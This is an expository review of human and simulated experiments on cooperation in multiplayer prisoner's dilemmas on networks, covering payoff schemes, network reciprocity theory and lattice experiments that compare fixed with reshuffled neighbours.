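# Cooperation over time in multiplayer prisoner's dilemmas on fixed networks

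## The game, the network and the ways of reshuffling players

In a multiplayer prisoner's dilemma on a network, each player chooses in every round whether to cooperate or defect. The choice applies to everyone linked to the player (the player's neighbours), and the player earns the sum of the payoffs from playing each of them. Researchers have run such games with people mainly to test an idea from simulations, that a fixed network lets cooperators settle next to one another and so do better than they would if anyone could meet anyone. Most of the experiments were less encouraging. *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2014) compared three of them. The cooperation rate, meaning the share of players who cooperate in a round, began between 55% and 70% and settled between 15% and 35%. A few fixed networks have nevertheless kept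 cooperation high. The experiments differ in their payoffs, the shape of the network and whether players keep their neighbours, and any of these could account for the difference.

### From two players to many

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the two-player game as an exchange of caps. Rose owns a red cap and Bill a blue one, but each likes the other's colour better. Either of them would rather own two caps than one, and any cap is better than none. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other. If Rose gives hers away, Bill does best to keep his and own two. If she keeps hers, he still does best to keep his, since otherwise he has none. Rose reasons the same way, so both keep the cap they like less, although both would have preferred to swap. Game theorists write the four payoffs as T for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation,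 P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

On a network the same four numbers apply to every link. Take a player with k neighbours (k is the player's degree), of whom m cooperate in this round. Cooperating earns Rm + S(k − m), and defecting earns Tm + P(k − m). The difference is what the player gives up by cooperating:

(T − R)m + (P − S)(k − m)

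Each cooperating neighbour adds T − R to the cost of cooperating, and each defecting neighbour adds P − S. Unless these amounts are equal, the cost depends on how many of the player's neighbours cooperate. Grujić, Cuesta and Sánchez (2012), in *On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators*, described this as an important difference from the standard public goods game, the usual laboratory model of group cooperation, in which contributing costs the same however many others contribute.

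### Two payoff schemes

Experiments on networks have mostly used one of two sets of payoffs. One is the weak prisoner's dilemma, where P equals S, so cooperating and defecting pay the same against a defector. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, paid 7 cents for mutual cooperation, 10 cents for defecting on a cooperator and nothing to anyone who faced a defector. A player with m cooperating neighbours therefore earned 7m cents by cooperating and 10m cents by defecting.

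In the donation game, a cooperator pays a cost c for each neighbour and each neighbour receives a benefit b, while a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. A player with k neighbours, m of whom cooperate, earns bm − ck by cooperating and bm by defecting, so cooperating lowers a player's payoff by ck however many neighbours cooperate. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, set c at 10 points per neighbour and b at 20, 40 or 60. With two neighbours and b = 60, a cooperator gives up 20 points however many of them cooperate.

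| Neighbours who cooperate | Weak version, k = 8: cooperate / defect | Cost of cooperating | Donation game, k = 2, b = 60, c = 10: cooperate / defect | Cost of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 0 | −20 / 0 | 20 |
| Half | 28 / 40 | 12 | 40 / 60 | 20 |
| All | 56 / 80 | 24 | 100 / 120 | 20 |

In the weak version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player surrounded by defectors loses nothing by cooperating, while a player surrounded by cooperators gains the most by defecting. Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues use a borrowed phrase to describe the weak game as involving greed but not fear. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) calls a dilemma "offensive" if defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, and "neutral" if the gain is equal. By this definition, the weak version is an extreme offensive dilemma and the donation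 game is a neutral one.

In the weak version, a defector with at least one cooperating neighbour always earns about 43% more than a cooperator in the same position. In the donation game in the table, the defector earns 50% more when one neighbour cooperates but only 20% more when both do. A donation-game player who compares payoffs as ratios could therefore see cooperation as a smaller sacrifice when both neighbours cooperate, although it always means giving up the same number of points.

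The payoff scheme of an experiment is not always explicit. One of the three experiments that Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues compared, run by a group in Plön, Germany, paid 3 for mutual cooperation, 4 for defecting on a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Players did not pay directly to give to their neighbours, but cooperating always cost them 1 per neighbour, as in a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 in which everyone also receives 1 per link. The other two paid 7 for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting on a cooperator and 0 otherwise, so comparing cooperation rates across the three experiments also means comparing different costs of cooperating.

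In both schemes, everyone gains if everyone cooperates. In the weak game, a player with eight neighbours earns 56 cents if the whole network cooperates and nothing if everyone defects.

### Why a player cannot punish a single defector

In a repeated game between two people, a player can respond to a partner's defection by defecting in return. The loss falls only on the partner, who can work out the reason for it. Players who must choose one action for all their neighbours cannot single out a defector in this way.

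Suppose a player in the weak game has seven cooperating neighbours and one who defects. If the player switches to defection to punish the defector, the defector loses 10 cents per round, but the seven cooperators lose 7 cents each, or 49 in total. The player's payoff rises from 49 to 70 cents, so the neighbours cannot tell punishment from greed. Some of them may defect in turn, which hurts their own neighbours, most of whom were not involved. If the player keeps cooperating instead, the defector keeps earning 10 cents a round from the player.

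The evidence on pairs and larger groups fits this reasoning. Gallotti and Grujić (2018), in *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation*, compared fixed pairs with the eight-neighbour game, both with weak payoffs. Cooperation started near 60% in both. It rose to almost full cooperation in the pairs after about 70 rounds and fell to about 20% in the larger game. The two experiments also differed in many other ways, including the numbers of participants and rounds, so the comparison does not test this reasoning in isolation.

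Martínez-Martínez and Normann kept the payoffs for full cooperation, full defection, and a lone cooperator or defector the same in groups of two to nine, and still found cooperation rates of 57% in pairs and 13% in groups of nine. They explain the difference by the risk of cooperating. A player who cooperates until somebody defects, and then defects for good, profits in the long run only if all the others begin by cooperating as well. If each of them does so with a probability of one half, a single partner will cooperate half the time, but eight partners will all cooperate only once in 256 tries. In these groups everyone interacted with everyone else, and players saw the share of cooperators but not who had defected. Players on a network can usually see which neighbour defected, but they still cannot respond to that neighbour alone.

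### Shapes of network

A lattice is a square grid on which each player's neighbours are the four nearest or the eight surrounding players, with opposite edges joined so there is no border. A ring is a circle on which each player has the same number of neighbours on either side, which was one, two or three in the experiments of Rand and colleagues. A random network links pairs of players by chance, so most players have close to the average number of neighbours. In a network with hubs, most players have few neighbours and a handful have very many.

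Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, simulated play on a lattice, a random network and a network with hubs, and compared these with a well-mixed population, in which any player is equally likely to meet any other. Large experiments with people have covered fewer kinds of network. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) describes one with 625 people on a lattice, each with four neighbours, and 604 on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16.

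The cost of cooperating depends on a player's degree, or number of neighbours. In the weak game, if half of a player's neighbours cooperate, cooperating costs 3 cents for a player with two neighbours and 24 cents for a hub with sixteen. The network's shape also affects whether a player's neighbours are linked to each other. No two neighbours are linked on the lattice with four neighbours per player, but 3 in 7 of the possible pairs are linked on the lattice with eight, so a defection there reaches several people who also affect one another. Simulations have tied this overlap to the survival of cooperation, so it is awkward to treat the two lattices as the same condition.

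### Four regimes

After each round, players typically see each neighbour's last action and payoff. The payoff can also reveal how that neighbour's own neighbours acted. In the weak game, for example, a neighbour who cooperated and earned 28 cents must have had four cooperating neighbours. How useful this information is depends on whether the same people will be there in the next round.

In a fixed network, every player keeps the same neighbours for the whole game. Players can therefore learn who cooperates steadily, notice who has just changed, and see how their neighbours respond to their own choices. Cooperating now may bring cooperation from the same people later. Cooperators can also form clusters, and according to the theory of network reciprocity, fixed networks favour cooperation because of this clustering.

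One way to reshuffle players is to keep the network fixed and move them to random positions on it after every round. Players still see information about their neighbours from the last round, but most of those neighbours have moved elsewhere. On the lattice of 169 players that Grujić and colleagues used in 2010, the chance that a given old neighbour is a neighbour again is 8 in 168, less than 5%. A player can therefore learn only how cooperative the population is as a whole, from a sample of eight.

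Reshuffling players at random every round is the usual control for a fixed network. It removes both the clusters and the chance to repay particular people, so we cannot tell from a difference between the two conditions which loss mattered. In small sessions, players may also soon meet the same neighbours again, which weakens the control. On a ring of eight players with two neighbours each, every new neighbour has a 2 in 7 chance of being one of the last two, and the laboratory sessions of Rand and colleagues averaged 8.4 people. Players cannot recognise each other, but a player's influence on a past neighbour can still affect that player later.

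Reshuffling between games means that players keep the same neighbours for a game of many rounds and then get new ones. Within a game, they can learn as much as on a fixed network. In the next game, they can use only their general experience of how people play, not what they learned about individuals. Martínez-Martínez and Normann reshuffled their groups this way before each of 21 games and made sure that no group had the same members twice.

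Under **partner choice**, players decide which links to make or cut. This restores a player's ability to respond to a single defector, by cutting that link and continuing to cooperate with everyone else. In Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, players tended to cut links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators, and cooperation stayed high except when players could update their links only rarely. Partner choice is the only one of these regimes in which players need to know something about people who are not yet their neighbours for it to work.

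### Why players often do not know when the game ends

If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody can retaliate against a defection in it, so the main selfish reason to cooperate in that round disappears. Players who foresee this have less reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. People rarely follow this reasoning all the way, but they tend to defect more as a known end approaches. It would then be hard to tell whether cooperation fell because the end was near or because of how players' neighbours behaved.

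Experimenters use different methods to keep players from anticipating the last round. Grujić and colleagues drew the number of rounds at random between 40 and 60, and their three games lasted 47, 60 and 58 rounds. Rand and colleagues withheld the number in their 15-round online games, but were not worried about the end of their laboratory games because they thought people lose count over 50 rounds. Martínez-Martínez and Normann, whose players could change their action at any moment, stopped each game after a random time averaging 60 seconds. Their method has the advantage of keeping the expected time left constant however long the game has run, whereas a game limited to between 40 and 60 rounds must be close to its end once round 55 has passed.

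An open end can also give self-interested players a reason to cooperate. Suppose that all the neighbours in a weak game cooperate, and that each would respond to a defection by defecting in every later round. A player who defects gains 3 cents per neighbour once and loses 7 cents per neighbour in every round after that. Cooperating pays better as long as the chance of another round is above 30%. In the donation game with b = 60 and c = 10, the threshold is one in six. Neither threshold depends on the number of neighbours. A game that lasts 50 rounds on average has a 98% chance of continuing after each round, well above both thresholds.

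## Simulated clusters of cooperators and the first tests with people, 1992 to 2010

The theory of network reciprocity goes back to a computer simulation that the biologists Martin Nowak and Robert May published in 1992. Their players could not remember earlier rounds or plan ahead. Each one copied whichever neighbour had just earned the most, and cooperators still survived. The first experiments with people followed about a decade later.

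### Copying the best-paid neighbour

Robert May set out the rules in *Necessity and Chance*, the text of his 1994 lecture. Every site on a square lattice holds a player who either always cooperates or always defects. In each round, each player plays their eight neighbours and adds up the payoffs of a weak prisoner's dilemma, scaled so that the payoff for mutual cooperation is 1 and T is above 1. Each player then adopts the action that earned the most among themselves and their neighbours. All players update at the same time, and the rules involve no randomness.

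A defector always earns more than a cooperator from the link between them, so it is not obvious how cooperators could survive. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Szabó and Fáth's review of such simulations, works through the payoffs along a straight edge between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors. The last column below applies the same counts to the 7-cent and 10-cent payoffs that Grujić and colleagues used with people in 2010.

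| Position | Cooperating neighbours | Payoff | With 7 and 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator one row behind the edge | 8 | 8 | 56 |
| Cooperator on the edge | 5 | 5 | 35 |
| Defector on the edge | 3 | 3T | 30 |
| Defector one row behind the edge | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A defector on the edge has neighbours across it who earned 5 by cooperating. If 3T is less than 5 (T below 5/3), the defector copies them and the block of cooperators advances by a row. A cooperator on the edge may earn less than the defector opposite, but it also has a neighbour behind it who met no defectors and earned 8, so it switches only if 3T is more than 8 (T above 8/3). Between these two values the edge stays where it is, because the cooperators there copy the ones behind them. Payoffs of 7 and 10 cents correspond to a T of about 1.43, so straight edges of cooperators would have advanced in the 2010 experiment if people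 had followed this rule.

A single defector does limited damage. Surrounded by cooperators, it earns 8T, more than anyone nearby, so all eight neighbours copy it. The nine defectors then mostly face one another and earn much less. As long as T is below 7/5, the eight converts soon go back to cooperating, and the patch alternates between one defector and nine.

Cooperators need a cluster of a certain size. In a three-by-three block, the other eight cooperators are all next to the middle one, who earns 8, so the block survives for any T below 8/3. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) gives the same limit for any rectangle of cooperators at least three players long and wide. Such blocks are common at the start only if many players cooperate. When each player cooperates with a probability of 70%, about one in 25 three-by-three squares consists entirely of cooperators, compared with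 one in 512 at 50% and about one in 50,000 at 30%. For most values of T, the final cooperation rate therefore depends on how many players cooperate at the start.

In May's version of the simulation, each player also plays against themselves, which helps cooperators a little. Clusters of defectors grow when T is above 1.8, and clusters of cooperators grow when T is below 2. Between 1.8 and 2, both kinds expand, collide and break up indefinitely, and the share of cooperators hovers around 32% from almost any starting point. Cooperation among people on fixed networks has often settled near that figure, but this is probably a coincidence, because the 32% follows from the geometry of growing and shrinking squares and holds only in this narrow range of T.

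Other features of the set-up mattered less. May reported that cooperators and defectors still coexisted over a broad range of T when he and Nowak scattered the players irregularly, sometimes let a less successful neighbour win a site, or updated players continuously instead of all at once.

### When b/c exceeds k

Nowak and May relied mainly on computer runs, whereas Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, derived a condition that applies to many networks. They used the donation game, with cost c and benefit b per neighbour. At each step a random player dies, and the neighbours compete to fill the empty site with a copy of themselves. Among people, this can represent someone dropping a habit and picking up a neighbour's. A neighbour's chance of winning the site is proportional to their fitness, 1 − w + wP, where P is their payoff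 and w is a small number. Because w is small, a condition known as weak selection, the game is only one minor influence among many on who succeeds.

If payoffs had no effect at all, a single cooperator in a population of N players would still take over by luck with a probability of 1/N. Ohtsuki and colleagues treat cooperation as favoured if the probability is higher than this and if a single defector among cooperators has a probability below 1/N. When every player has k neighbours and the population is large, they found that cooperation is favoured if

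b/c > k

The reason is that new players settle beside the player they copy, so cooperators tend to have other cooperators around them. Suppose a cooperator and a defector are competing for an empty site, and each has k − 1 other neighbours. Under weak selection, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector among those k − 1, which adds b to its payoff. But the cooperator also pays c for each of its k neighbours, so its payoff exceeds the defector's by b − ck, which is positive when b/c is greater than k.

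This is easiest to see on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours. The descendants of one cooperator always form an unbroken stretch. When a site at the end of the stretch falls vacant, a cooperator and a defector compete for it. The cooperator's other neighbour is a cooperator, and the defector's is a defector. Ignoring what the vacant site would have given each of them, the cooperator earns b − 2c and the defector earns nothing, so the stretch tends to grow if b is more than twice c.

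On other networks, Ohtsuki and colleagues used pair approximation, a method that tracks how often each pair of player types occurs among neighbors and ignores larger patterns. The method is not exact in general, but their simulations with 100 and 500 players agreed well with the rule, and mathematicians later derived the same condition by exact methods. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) extended the approach to networks whose links differ in strength, replacing k with an "effective degree".

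The condition changes if players update in another way. If a random player either keeps their own action or copies a neighbour's, in proportion to payoffs, b/c must be greater than k + 2. If a successful player reproduces first and the copy then replaces a random neighbour, no ratio of b to c is high enough. The competing cooperator and defector are then neighbours, so the defector benefits from the cooperator. This cancels the cooperator's advantage of one extra cooperating neighbour, and the defector earns more because it gives up nothing.

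Ohtsuki and colleagues suggested testing the rule's prediction that people cooperate more when they have fewer neighbours. Rand and colleagues tested it in their 2014 experiments.

### Hubs, and the effect of reshuffling

Networks with hubs seemed to help cooperation even more. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (2006) describes simulations in which cooperators survived significantly better when some players had many more neighbours than others. These simulations used strong selection, where payoffs largely determine whom players copy. Under weak selection, Ohtsuki and colleagues could roughly predict the result from the average number of neighbours alone, though their rule fitted networks with hubs slightly less well than random networks.

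*Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi, 2018) gives an example of how a hub can help cooperation. A cooperator has ten neighbours, nine of whom cooperate. The tenth is a defector with no other cooperating neighbour. The hub earns 9b − 10c and the defector earns b, so the hub earns more if b is more than 1.25 times c. On a lattice where everyone has four neighbours, cooperators in a square of four each earn 2b − 4c and the defectors beside them earn b, so the cooperators earn more only if b is more than four times c. A defector on a hub also earns a lot at first, but loses that income once its neighbours copy it and stop cooperating.

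All of these effects require cooperators to stay near one another. If players move to random positions after every round, cooperators and defectors can expect the same number of cooperating neighbours. Defectors then earn more on average, so players copy them more often and cooperation declines. Szabó and Fáth show for two common copying rules that the share of cooperators tends to zero, however many neighbours each player has. Experimenters can therefore test the prediction that cooperation should survive on a fixed network with suitable payoffs and die out when the same players are reshuffled every round.

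### Assumptions about the players

The prediction depends on players copying whoever earns more, which is not always sensible. In the square of four cooperators, let b be 5 and c be 1. Each cooperator earns 6 and each defector next to them earns 5. If one of these defectors copies a cooperator, their payoff drops from 5 to 1, because the cooperator has two cooperating neighbours and the defector has only one. Dercole and colleagues argue for this reason that copying a higher-earning neighbour is a poor model of how people decide.

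The rule by which players copy their neighbours also matters. Nowak and May had found that a lattice helps cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but Hauert and Doebeli later found that it often harms cooperation in the snowdrift game, where cooperating is the best reply to a defector. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) traced the conflict to the update rules rather than the games. Nowak and May's players always copied the neighbour with the highest payoff, while Hauert and Doebeli used the replicator rule, under which players copy a neighbour with a higher payoff only with a certain probability. *Promotion of cooperation on networks* (2009) reports that, in a large set of simulations, a lattice had a significant effect on cooperation compared with a random network of the same degree only when many of a player's neighbours were also neighbours of each other.

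The simulated players also have no memory, so they cannot reward a neighbour for cooperating or retaliate against one who defects. People do remember their neighbours, so more cooperation on a fixed network than on a reshuffled one would not prove that clusters caused the difference. Finding no difference is easier to interpret, because it is evidence that neither memory nor clusters raised cooperation.

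### The first experiments

*Economic Networks in the Laboratory*, a survey by Kosfeld, describes one of the earliest tests, run by Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel. In one condition, 18 people sat on a ring and played their two nearest neighbours on either side for 80 rounds. In the other, people played in isolated groups of five, so each person again had four neighbours. Players saw their neighbours' actions and payoffs. Theory predicted more cooperation on the ring, where successful clusters could spread. Cooperation began near 30% in both conditions, but it fell below 5% on the ring and stayed at about its initial level in the isolated groups. Kirchkamp and Nagel also found that players did not learn by copying successful neighbours, but mainly repeated actions that had earned them high payoffs.

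Cassar (2007), in *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, had groups of 18 people play about 80 rounds on one of three networks, with four neighbours each on average. One was a ring like Kirchkamp and Nagel's, one was a "small-world" network made by moving a few of the ring's links to random places, which creates short cuts between distant players, and one was entirely random. Cooperation was hard to reach on all three and lowest on the small-world network. Players also cooperated less where more of their neighbours were linked to each other, whereas in simulations such overlap had seemed to help.

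Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, doubted that cooperation really differed between Cassar's networks. Cassar had compared total cooperation over all 80 rounds, and groups that start high tend to stay high. Suppose one group of 18 happens to begin with two more cooperators than another and the gap never closes. After 80 rounds the first group has made 160 more cooperative choices, but these count as only one piece of evidence, because they all come from the difference in how the groups began, which the network cannot have caused. Suri and Watts pointed out that the gaps between Cassar's networks were about as large in the early rounds as at the end, and that the statistical effect of the network's shape disappeared once Cassar controlled for the session in which people played.

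Their argument is strong but does not show that the networks had no effect. The early rounds in Cassar's comparison were rounds 1 to 20, long enough for neighbours to have influenced one another. Cassar ran only eleven games, three or four per network, and with so few groups even a fairly large effect could be hard to tell from chance. Because players kept their neighbours on all three networks, she also could not test whether keeping them mattered.

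### Sixteen players on a lattice

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, compared play with fixed and reshuffled neighbours. In 2003 and 2004 they recruited 400 first-semester biology students in Kiel, Cologne and Bonn and divided them into 25 groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds on a four-by-four lattice with joined edges, where everyone had four neighbours. The payoffs in this Plön experiment resemble a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, with each unit worth 10 cents. Over the whole game, each player would earn €10 if everyone always defected and €30 if everyone always cooperated.

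The students sat behind partitions and chose by pressing silent buttons. After each round, a small display showed their own choice and payoff and those of their four neighbours, with each player identified by a letter from a to p. In 15 of the groups, everyone kept the same neighbours throughout. In the other ten, everyone moved to a random position after every round. The students knew from the instructions whether they would keep the same neighbours, but not how many rounds they would play.

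In the first round, 70.0% of players cooperated in the groups with fixed neighbours and 70.6% in the reshuffled groups. Cooperation then fell in both, and the two levels stayed close. They differed significantly only in round 4, and this difference was no longer significant after Traulsen and colleagues corrected for making 25 comparisons, about one of which would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone.

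In the first 24 rounds, players in the fixed groups cooperated 1,569 times out of 5,760, or 27%. A steady fall from 70% to zero would have averaged 35%, so most of the fall must have come early. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the same data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* and compared the two conditions in more detail. The median player earned €15.40 with fixed neighbours and €15.00 with reshuffled ones. Neither the decline in cooperation nor the distribution of cooperation among individual players differed significantly between the conditions.

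An important strength of Traulsen and colleagues' experiment is that each group of students played under only one of the two regimes. In the larger experiments of 2010 to 2012, the same people played on a fixed network and a reshuffled one in turn. By the second game they had learned how others tend to behave, so a difference between the games could come from this experience as well as from reshuffling. The 25 groups are also independent of one another, which avoids the problem that Suri and Watts found in Cassar's pooled rounds.

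However, the small groups made the reshuffled regime a weaker control. Each player had only 15 possible neighbours, so each old neighbour had a 4 in 15 chance of being a neighbour again in the next round. On average, about one of a player's four neighbours carried over, and any two players met about every fourth round.

How strongly the result counts against the theory depends on the version. The rule of Ohtsuki and colleagues, published after the students had played, requires a b/c above 4 for cooperation on this lattice. Here b/c was only 3, so a collapse of cooperation on the fixed lattice is compatible with that rule. Under Nowak and May's rule, in which players copy their best-paid neighbour, the same payoffs should have helped cooperators to spread. Along a straight edge between cooperators and defectors, a cooperator would earn 90 cents and the defector opposite only 70, so the defector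 would switch. The experiment is therefore a fairer test of Nowak and May's rule, and Traulsen and colleagues also checked directly whether players copied their best-paid neighbour.

### How the players changed their choices

Early in the game, 62% of choices in the fixed groups matched what a player would have done by copying the best-paid neighbour, or by keeping their own action if it had paid best. The other 38% did not, and this share shrank by about 4% per round. At that rate, it would be about 15% by round 25.

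Some of the mismatches cannot come from any kind of copying. When a player and all four neighbours had defected, there was no cooperator to copy, but the player still cooperated in the next round in 25% of 1,400 such cases. When all five had cooperated, the player in the middle switched to defection 28% of the time. Even if all five were equally surrounded by cooperators, the chance that they would all cooperate again is only 0.72 to the fifth power, or 19%. All five cooperated in only 45 of the 5,760 choices. Traulsen and colleagues found no stable clusters of cooperators.

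Players were more likely to switch actions the more the best-paid neighbour with the opposite action had earned relative to them. But they did not follow the all-or-nothing rule of the simulations, and cooperators and defectors reacted differently. When a player had earned the same as the best-paid neighbour with the opposite action, the fitted curves gave a 53% chance of switching for cooperators and 31% for defectors.

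The 2012 reanalysis by Grujić and colleagues cast doubt on how much players copied their neighbours. Defection was almost always the best-paid action in a neighbourhood, so anyone who defected for any reason appeared to be copying the best-paid neighbour. To test this, they kept every player's choices but assigned neighbours at random, 10,000 times. Players matched their best-paid real neighbour only slightly more often than their best-paid random one. The difference was statistically significant here, although the same test on the 2010 lattice experiment had found no significant difference.

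Traulsen and colleagues also used a simulation to explain the decline. Their simulated players chose at random 76% of the time at first and about 30% of the time by the last round, and otherwise copied the best-paid neighbour. The simulation reproduced the falling cooperation curve, with almost no difference between fixed and reshuffled neighbours. But if the best-paid neighbour nearly always defects, these players cooperate only when they choose at random, and then only half the time. Their cooperation rate would be 38% at first and 15% at the end, averaging 25%, close to the real 27%. The 76% and 30% came from the share of real choices that did not match the best-paid neighbour, which for the same reason is roughly the share of real players who cooperated, so the simulation describes the decline without explaining much of it.

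Changes of strategy that copying does not explain are also labelled "random", though some may be deliberate. Traulsen and colleagues note that a player surrounded by cooperators may defect to get the highest possible payoff before somebody else does, or because they expect a neighbour to exploit them soon. Defecting for either reason would break up a cluster.

Grujić and colleagues found a pattern that fits the players' choices without assuming that they compared payoffs. Players who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again the more of their neighbours had cooperated, while players who had just defected were less likely to cooperate the more of their neighbours had done so. This pattern, called moody conditional cooperation, appeared equally in both conditions, even though the reshuffled players were reacting to neighbours who had mostly moved elsewhere by the next round. Hardly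 any players behaved like those Nowak and May had simulated, as nobody cooperated in every round and only 11 of the 400 students always defected.

Grujić and colleagues then simulated the fitted behaviour, in some cases on much larger lattices than the students had played on. They tested copying the best-paid neighbour with a share of random choices, copying with a probability that depends on payoffs, and moody conditional cooperation. Fixed and reshuffled neighbours led to the same level of cooperation under each of these rules. Nowak and May's result returned only when the random choices were removed from the first rule. On a large enough fixed lattice, cooperation then dropped at first and recovered as clusters formed and spread, while with reshuffled neighbours it fell to zero. A larger lattice alone would therefore probably not have sustained clusters in the experiment, although Grujić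 and colleagues caution that other payoffs might change the result.

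## Large fixed networks against networks reshuffled every round, 2010 to 2012

A four-by-four lattice of sixteen players has little room for clusters, since a three-by-three block of cooperators would fill more than half of it. Two experiments in Spain used much larger networks, one with 169 people and one with 1,229. In both, the same people played first with fixed neighbours and then with neighbours who changed after every round.

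### 169 players on one lattice

For the earlier experiment, Grujić and colleagues invited 225 students from the engineering campus of a Madrid university, and 178 turned up. The 13 by 13 lattice had room for 169 players, so the last nine to arrive went home with their €10 attendance fee. Each player had eight neighbours and played the weak prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7 and 10 cents. They sat in 11 computer rooms with cardboard panels between the desks and chose between two colours, blue for cooperating and yellow for defecting. The instructions explained what each colour would earn but never called the game a prisoner's dilemma. If a player took longer than 30 seconds, the computer chose instead, repeating the player's last choice four times out of five. In more than 90% of the rounds, the computer chose for four players or fewer.

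The experiment had three phases, and the players knew about all three. They kept the same neighbours for the first 47 rounds. For the next 60 rounds they moved to random positions after every round. For the last 58 rounds they had fixed neighbours again, but not the ones from the first phase.

With fixed neighbours, more than half of the players cooperated in the first round. Cooperation then fell quickly and levelled off after about 25 rounds, the full length of the game that Traulsen and colleagues ran with groups of 16. Under reshuffling, cooperation stayed around 20% throughout. When fixed neighbours returned, 32% of players cooperated in the first round, and cooperation then fell faster than before. Late in both fixed phases, it was about as low as under reshuffling.

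In theory, clusters of cooperators should raise cooperation on a fixed lattice. Grujić and colleagues looked for clusters among the players who cooperated more than two-thirds of the time whatever their neighbours did. In the first phase there were only three such players, none of them next to each other. In the last phase there were nine, and on average each had 1.33 neighbours of the same kind, compared with 0.39 if the nine had been scattered at random. Players could not choose their positions, so some neighbours probably encouraged each other to keep cooperating. This is a small amount of the clustering that the theory needs, but nine people out of 169 are too few to raise the overall cooperation rate much.

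### What copying the best-paid neighbour would have led to

Grujić and colleagues also repeated Nowak and May's simulation on a 13-by-13 lattice with the payoffs of their experiment. Cooperation ended at either zero or close to 100%, depending on the starting arrangement, and never near the level observed in the experiment.

The payoffs explain why there is so little in between. A three-by-three block of cooperators surrounded by defectors grows by a row on every side each round and fills the whole lattice in five rounds. Its sides advance, as a straight edge would at these payoffs. At each corner, the cooperator earns 21 cents and the best-paid defector nearby earns 20, so the defector diagonally outside the corner switches to cooperation too. But a random start may not include such a block. If 55% of players cooperate at random, a lattice of 169 players contains on average only 0.8 such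 blocks. Other shapes can survive too, but a small difference in who cooperates at the start can decide the outcome.

People might still have copied their best-paid neighbour some of the time, since more than 70% of choices in both fixed phases matched what the best-paid player in the neighbourhood had just done. But if 80% of players defect and the best-paid neighbour is a defector 90% of the time, players who ignore their neighbours will still match the best-paid one 74% of the time.

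Grujić and colleagues therefore compared the real players with players shuffled to random positions, as they had for the groups of 16. They found no significant difference. In questionnaires after the game, nobody reported copying the best-paid neighbour.

Grujić and colleagues applied the same test to all three lattice experiments in their 2014 comparison. Between 63% and 76% of choices matched, again close to the results for shuffled players. They added that even a real tendency to copy would have helped cooperation only if players always followed it, since other choices break up clusters of cooperators.

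Comparing real and shuffled players can miss weak copying. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, tested for copying more directly by hiding the information it requires from some groups. They had 144 people play 50 rounds in groups of 16 on a fixed four-by-four lattice. Five groups saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, while the other four saw only the choices. In both conditions, cooperation fell from 50% to about 30% in roughly ten rounds.

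Players who had earned much less than a neighbour who chose the other action were more likely to switch actions if their group could see payoffs. Grujić and Lenaerts interpret this as copying, although they concede that players may just be reacting emotionally to a large gap in earnings. Their statistical model treats each of the 7,200 choices as separate evidence, but there were only nine groups and players in the same group influenced one another, so the model overstates the certainty of the effect.

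Even if players do copy in this way, it probably doesn't raise cooperation much. Defectors usually earn the most, so players who notice the highest earners mostly have a reason to defect. In Grujić and Lenaerts's model, players who could see payoffs cooperated somewhat less.

### 1,229 players on two networks

The shape of the network may not matter if people respond to what their neighbours do and not to what those neighbours earn. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues predicted this for lattices and for networks with hubs, using simulations in which players reacted to their neighbours as the people in Madrid had. In earlier simulations, where players copied successful neighbours, hubs had been particularly good for cooperation.

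Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this on 20 December 2011 with 1,229 pupils, aged 17 or 18, at 42 secondary schools in the Spanish region of Aragon. They placed 625 on a 25-by-25 lattice, where everyone had four neighbours, and 604 on a network with hubs, where players had 2 to 16 neighbours. On the hub network, the share of players with k neighbours was proportional to k to the power of −2.7. By this formula, about 57% of players had two neighbours, and about 3%, or 17 people, had ten or more.

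The pupils played in their schools' computer rooms with a teacher present. The organisers assigned positions at random and gave different players different pairs of colours, so looking at the next screen was of little use. Everyone kept the same neighbours for 51 rounds, then moved to a random position after each of 59 further rounds, always with the same number of neighbours. Again, the players did not know the number of rounds.

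The payoffs were also 7 and 10, but in units that the organisers later converted into euros. *Gender Differences in Cooperation* (Molina, Giménez-Nadal and colleagues, 2013), which analysed the same data, gives the budget as €10,500, or about €8.50 per person. At that rate, a player on the lattice gave up roughly 4 cents per round by cooperating when half the neighbours cooperated. In Madrid, where players had eight neighbours, the same choice cost 12 cents.

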